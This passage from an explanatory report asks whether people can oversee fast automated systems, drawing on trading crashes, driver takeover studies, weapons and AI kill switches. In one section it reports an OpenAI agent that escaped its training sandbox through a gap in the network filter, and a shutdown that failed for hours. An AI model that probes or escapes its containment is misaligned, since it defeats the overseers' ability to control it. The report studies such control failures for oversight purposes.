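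Evidence on whether language models herd is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites one study in which similar prompts led to correlated trading and another in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their input. But in Federal Reserve experiments, language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information.

Kazinnik (2026) compared two kinds of AI investor in a mutual fund. Withdrawals can force the fund to sell assets at a loss, so each investor has more reason to leave if others are leaving. Investors that used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning, coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language-model investors held more varied beliefs, which weakened their coordination. A shared model is therefore not enough to make agents act alike. Shared instructions and information probably matter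 more, since the agents had these in common in the studies that found similar behaviour.

Few of these studies provide evidence about speed. Simulated markets usually advance in rounds, and each round ends only when every agent has answered. TwinMarket, for example, ran up to 1,000 investor agents and reproduced bubbles and the tendency of volatile periods to cluster, but these results would be the same whether each agent took a second or an hour to answer.

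Researchers could measure similarity in live trading with a standard index of herding that Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny introduced for fund managers in 1992:

H = |b − p| − A.

For one share, b is the fraction of active traders who are buying, p is the average of that fraction across all shares, and A is the difference between b and p that chance alone would produce. The index H is the absolute difference between b and p, minus A. If 80 of 100 agents buy a share and p is 50%, H is 0.30 − 0.04, or 0.26. If eight of ten agents buy it, chance explains more of the difference, and H is 0.18. No study in the survey applied the index to agents in a live market.

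### Which interactions are already too fast to follow?

People already cannot read all of even one ordinary agent's output as fast as the agent writes it. They also cannot check each action in an AI-run intrusion that makes several requests a second, or in a population of agents that takes hundreds of actions a second. But a person can still notice and stop any of these, because each lasts minutes or hours.

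A negotiation between two agents is an intermediate case. Ten messages of 200 tokens each take about 32 seconds at the slower speed in the table and 13 at the faster one, while a person needs six minutes to read them. A person could interrupt the negotiation at any point, but without having read most of it.

Trading by language models is not yet too fast for people to respond to, unlike subsecond trading. The models take seconds or minutes to decide, and the conventional programs around them perform the faster actions. No public record shows a large population of language-model agents reacting to one another within a second.

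A useful measure of change would be the number of linked actions that agents complete in one human response time, where each action responds to the one before. If the response time is T_h and each step takes T, the number is

T_h / T.

Language-model agents already act faster than people can diagnose faults, but not faster than people can press a stop button. If a person needs five minutes to diagnose a fault, an agent that takes 3.15 seconds a step completes 95 steps in that time, and would complete 240 at 1.25 seconds a step. If a person needs one second to press a stop button, the agent completes only 0.3 of a 3.15-second step, whereas a trading program that responds in two milliseconds can respond 500 times.

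Researchers could calculate this number more reliably for agents than for trading programs, because an agent's log, unlike a price record, can include the message that prompted each action. But these logs are hard to get. The studies covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance* record messages or coordination almost entirely within one firm's systems or a simulated market, and none follows agents from different firms in a live market. If logs from a live market showed the typical gap between linked actions falling from seconds to less than half a second, people would no longer have time even to press the button.

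## What can people still oversee when events end before they can react?

People can control a fast system by approving each action before the system takes it, setting limits in advance that another machine enforces, or using a stop button. Each method needs a person at a different moment, so the methods stop working at different system speeds.

### Approval, supervision and limits

If a person must approve every action, the system can run no faster than that person. Approval also does little good if the reviewer does not understand the action. In 2022, a Citigroup trader set off a fall in European share prices after overriding warnings that might have prevented it.

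Under supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it (a human on the loop). The harm done before it stops is roughly

r × (D + S),

where r is the harm per minute, D is the detection time and S is the time from detection until the system has stopped. If a program loses $10 million a minute and its owner can afford to lose $20 million, D and S together must be less than two minutes. If the event is shorter than D, supervision can only prevent a repeat.

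People can make decisions before the event by setting limits. For example, they can choose the largest position a trading program may hold, and a machine then blocks any order that would exceed it. That machine can be as fast as the program it controls, but it checks only what its designers thought to include.

| Length of event | Example | Approval of each action | Supervision with power to stop | Limits set in advance |
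|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Goldman Sachs drop in 2008 | Would rule out trading at this speed | Too late, except to prevent a repeat | Can act during the event |
| Seconds to a minute | Flood of traffic against a Cloudflare customer | Too slow to be practical | May work if someone is watching with a stop ready | Can act during the event |
| Minutes to hours | Citigroup order in 2022 | Practical for large or unusual actions | Works if someone recognises the problem | Can act before anyone notices |

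People can help correct the outcome of an event no matter how fast it happened. An exchange can spend an afternoon deciding which trades to cancel after a crash that lasted half a second.

### How quickly people take over from automation

Supervision assumes that a person can step in when something goes wrong. Researchers have tested this extensively with cars that drive themselves until the driver needs to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 of these studies, nearly all done in driving simulators, which contained 520 average take-over times from 4,556 participants. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to brake, steer or press a button after a take-over request or hazard.

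Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so those drivers had no reason to hurry. Drivers took 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most eight seconds away or the researchers had told them to react as fast as possible, and 3.95 seconds when there was little danger. Holding a phone or similar device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers taking over for the second time were one second faster, which suggests that practice would also help people who supervise other systems.

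The benefit of an alert is less certain. Zhang and colleagues found that a request to take over saved 0.58 seconds compared with leaving drivers to notice the problem themselves. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, gives a much larger reduction of about 65%.

Safety depends more on the slowest drivers than on the average. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that individuals may take much longer than these averages, and that collisions are the outliers. Suppose a group's response times average three seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. One driver in 20 would then need more than 5.8 seconds, and one in 100 more than eight. The spread can be far wider when nothing is urgent. In a Southampton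 University experiment described in The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

Drivers also take much longer to understand the traffic than to touch the controls. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched videos of a three-lane road, each lasting one to 20 seconds, then placed the surrounding cars on a plan and judged their relative speeds. Their placements stopped improving once the videos lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who brakes after 2.72 seconds may therefore have little idea of what is behind the car.

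Drivers take even longer to regain steady control. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulator experiment in which drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Drivers did better when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away, probably because they could prepare for the regular handovers.

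These times are only a rough guide for traders and grid operators, who have more training but also face problems they have never seen. A driver can look at the road, but someone who supervises thousands of orders has to work out what the program is doing from summaries and alerts.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the order router at the US broker Knight Capital malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, far longer than any of these handovers lasted. The router was a program that split customers' orders and sent the parts to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the firm lost more than $460 million.

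Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The code reused a software switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, so the switch still activated Power Peg on that server.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 without testing Power Peg again. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, at nearly 1,500 a second, and left Knight with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

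Knight's staff had a warning before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their screen did not show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

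Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and increased the losses. Knight had time to act, but its staff misdiagnosed the problem. They could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause, and the SEC criticised the firm for having no clear guidance on when to do so.

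A limit set in advance could have stopped Knight's faulty trading almost immediately. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. The account's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. Even at a tenth of that pace, they would have passed the limit within ten seconds. A strict limit might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading, because the account also held positions from other sources, but each minute of the failure cost Knight about $10 million.

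### Pauses that give people time

Automatic halts stop a fast process when it reaches a limit, which gives people time to examine it and decide what to do. The five-second pause in futures trading in 2010 was long enough to send a prepared order. US exchanges later adopted longer pauses for individual shares under the limit-up/limit-down system, which blocks trades outside a band around the average price of the previous five minutes. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for at least five minutes.

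The band for most large companies is 5% during most of the day, so it would not have stopped the 1.6% Goldman Sachs drop. Narrower bands would stop more of these events but would also interrupt ordinary trading more often.

The system was severely tested on 24 August 2015, when US markets fell sharply at the opening after losses in other countries. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, an article on a preliminary SEC report, reports 1,278 halts that day. Many affected exchange-traded funds. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes SEC chair Mary Jo White as saying that some of these products also traded far below the value of their assets.

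Trading halts in individual shares can make an exchange-traded fund harder to price. Market makers normally use arbitrage to keep the fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, which requires current prices for those shares and the ability to trade them. Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of 100 companies' shares, and 20 of them have halted. If each of those might reopen anywhere from unchanged to 10% lower, the fund's value is uncertain by 2%. A cautious market maker will bid at least 2% less, or not at all. The fund's price may then fall far enough to halt trading in the fund too.

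The pauses gave people time to react but removed some of the information they needed to decide what to do. Each halt was reasonable for the individual share, but the fund depended on many shares that stopped and restarted at different times. Halting all related trading together would avoid this problem, but it would also stop markets that were working normally.

### What can happen in 35 seconds?

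AI companies have begun to build similar controls for their own models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a November 2026 statement, a central system can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Monitoring software sends the job's identifier to the system, which refuses the job's next request for output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) attributes the delay to a layer that temporarily stores permissions, and reports that OpenAI wants to make the stop immediate. If the control system fails, it blocks all requests by default.

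In 35 seconds, an agent that takes 3.15 seconds a step could complete 11 more steps, and 1,000 agents that each act every two seconds could take 17,500 actions. The fastest intruder CrowdStrike recorded in 2025 moved to a second machine in 27 seconds. Halting a model's output does not recall a message the model has already sent, and it may not stop a conventional program the model has started on another computer.

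Detecting a problem and deciding what to do can take far longer than the shutdown itself. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training environment found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

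Thirty-five seconds is only 0.4% of two and a half hours, so a stop that reliably took that long would have been a large improvement. But an automatic stop already existed on paper in September, and it failed when OpenAI needed it. The company therefore has to keep testing the whole sequence from alert to shutdown, not only the speed of the last step.

### Weapons that fire without individual approval

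Decades ago, at least for defence, armed forces accepted setting limits on automatic weapons instead of approving each shot. Phalanx, an automatic gun on many warships, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once its crew switches it to automatic mode. Some tanks carry systems that shoot down rockets. A rocket fired from 100 metres away and travelling at 300 metres per second arrives in a third of a second, so nobody could approve each shot. People choose when to switch the system on, and its designers decide what it may target.

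The US Patriot air-defence system gives its crew more time, but a Patriot battery still shot down an allied British Tornado jet in March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The jet's identification signal was not working, and the battery lacked the communications equipment to check with others. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed.

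A minute is more than 20 times the average handover time for drivers. But the Patriot crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little training in recognising false alarms. They approved the launch without an independent way to judge it.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that the order was to ready the launchers, not to fire, but that the battery was in automatic mode and launched missiles. So the crew was supervising the system without understanding what it would do next. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

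Scharre also warns of a "flash war", in which automated forces on opposing sides respond to each other and escalate before their commanders can intervene. He compares this to a flash crash, but notes that a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, while no outside authority can pause a war.

The comparison is open to doubt. Ships, aircraft and most missiles take minutes or hours to reach their targets, so commanders would usually have time to react during ten successive exchanges of fire. Governments also have strong reasons not to let a machine start a war, and they can allow automatic fire only against incoming weapons. But each side can trust its own restrictions more easily than the enemy's, and fear of being slower could lead both to relax them. The argument about travel time also does not apply to cyber-attacks or radio jamming.

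No known war has started in this way, so Scharre's warning rests largely on analogy. The analogy is uncertain, because long chains of programs reacting to one another do not appear to explain most subsecond crashes. The Patriot cases are better evidence for a narrower concern, that a single automated system can misclassify a target and the people in charge can fail to correct it even when they have a minute to do so.

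### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour and stay aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much. They must also be able to override the system or stop it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

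A stop button alone cannot provide effective oversight of an event that lasts half a second. Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly allows for this, because oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy, and providers can build them into the system. A provider could therefore argue that automatic limits are part of human oversight. It would still have to show that people can understand and interrupt the system, which may be hard when many systems interact. It is also not always obvious how to halt a system safely. During the Iberian blackout, each power plant that disconnected to protect itself made the voltage problem worse.

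The EU AI Act does not cover most of the systems that already interact within a second. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in electricity supply but not ordinary algorithmic trading. An inverter whose controls follow fixed rules would probably not count as an AI system.

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes. EU rules require trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once and to have monitoring systems that raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. A fast program can send thousands of orders in that time, so the alert helps people supervise trading but cannot replace limits that apply before each order.

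A rule about limits achieves little if a firm does not connect the limits to its systems, as Knight's case shows. The US rule had applied to Knight for about a year. Its compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and checked that these worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but the rule required certification that its controls complied.

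US politicians have proposed similar duties for AI since the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. Stan describes a House bill that would let the homeland security secretary order a dangerous system to slow down or shut down, and a Senate bill that would leave control of the shutdown switch with the companies. In September, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Regular checks address the failure in OpenAI's incident more directly than a legal power to order a shutdown. Copies of a large model can run in many data centres, including some the developer may not control, so one switch may not reach them all.

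### Can people choose the right limits in advance?

If people cannot react in time, it seems natural to move oversight to design, preset limits and later reversal. The Knight case supports this view because two safeguards could have worked without anyone responding at the router's speed. A second technician could have noticed the missing code, and a working limit on the account could have stopped the orders within seconds.

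The objection is that designers cannot foresee every interaction. Knight limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the best quote at the time the router received it. The limit had no effect while prices moved less than that, and it did not apply to the 212 orders that caused the failure, because they arrived before the market opened. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally traded on test data, and it responded with safeguards against that particular mistake.

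A limit on total harm is more robust than one aimed at a particular cause. Knight could decide that an account should not exceed $2 million without foreseeing that old code would start running on one server. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists containment and blocking safeguards alongside monitoring, and a barrier around a system can likewise work even if nobody predicts what the system will do.

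Firms that each stay within their own limits can still sell too much together. If 100 firms each allow a program to sell $50 million of shares, and the same news triggers every program, they can sell $5 billion at once, more than the $4.1 billion order that preceded the 2010 crash. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has suggested that AI agents reacting in unison may require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). An exchange or grid operator can set a limit for the whole system, but it often cannot see what each participant's software is about to do.

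Limits can also interact with one another. The halts of August 2015 made funds harder to price, and the inverters in the Blue Cut fire shut down because of settings meant to protect them. These limits caused problems, but live supervision would not necessarily have done better, because people could not have intervened within the 10 milliseconds that those inverters waited. The practical response is to test limits together on recorded or simulated crises, and to introduce new software gradually. Knight installed its code in stages, but that only helps if someone checks each stage.

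In some fields, people can make up for mistakes in the limits by reversing actions afterwards. Exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades after the 2010 crash, but they cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, and the firm bore the loss on the rest. Nobody can recall stolen data or a missile. Designers can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying its final effect. For example, a payment agent could agree to a purchase within a second, while the bank holds the money for an hour and asks a person to approve anything unusual. This gives the person time to decide, but it is suitable only where an hour's delay does no harm.
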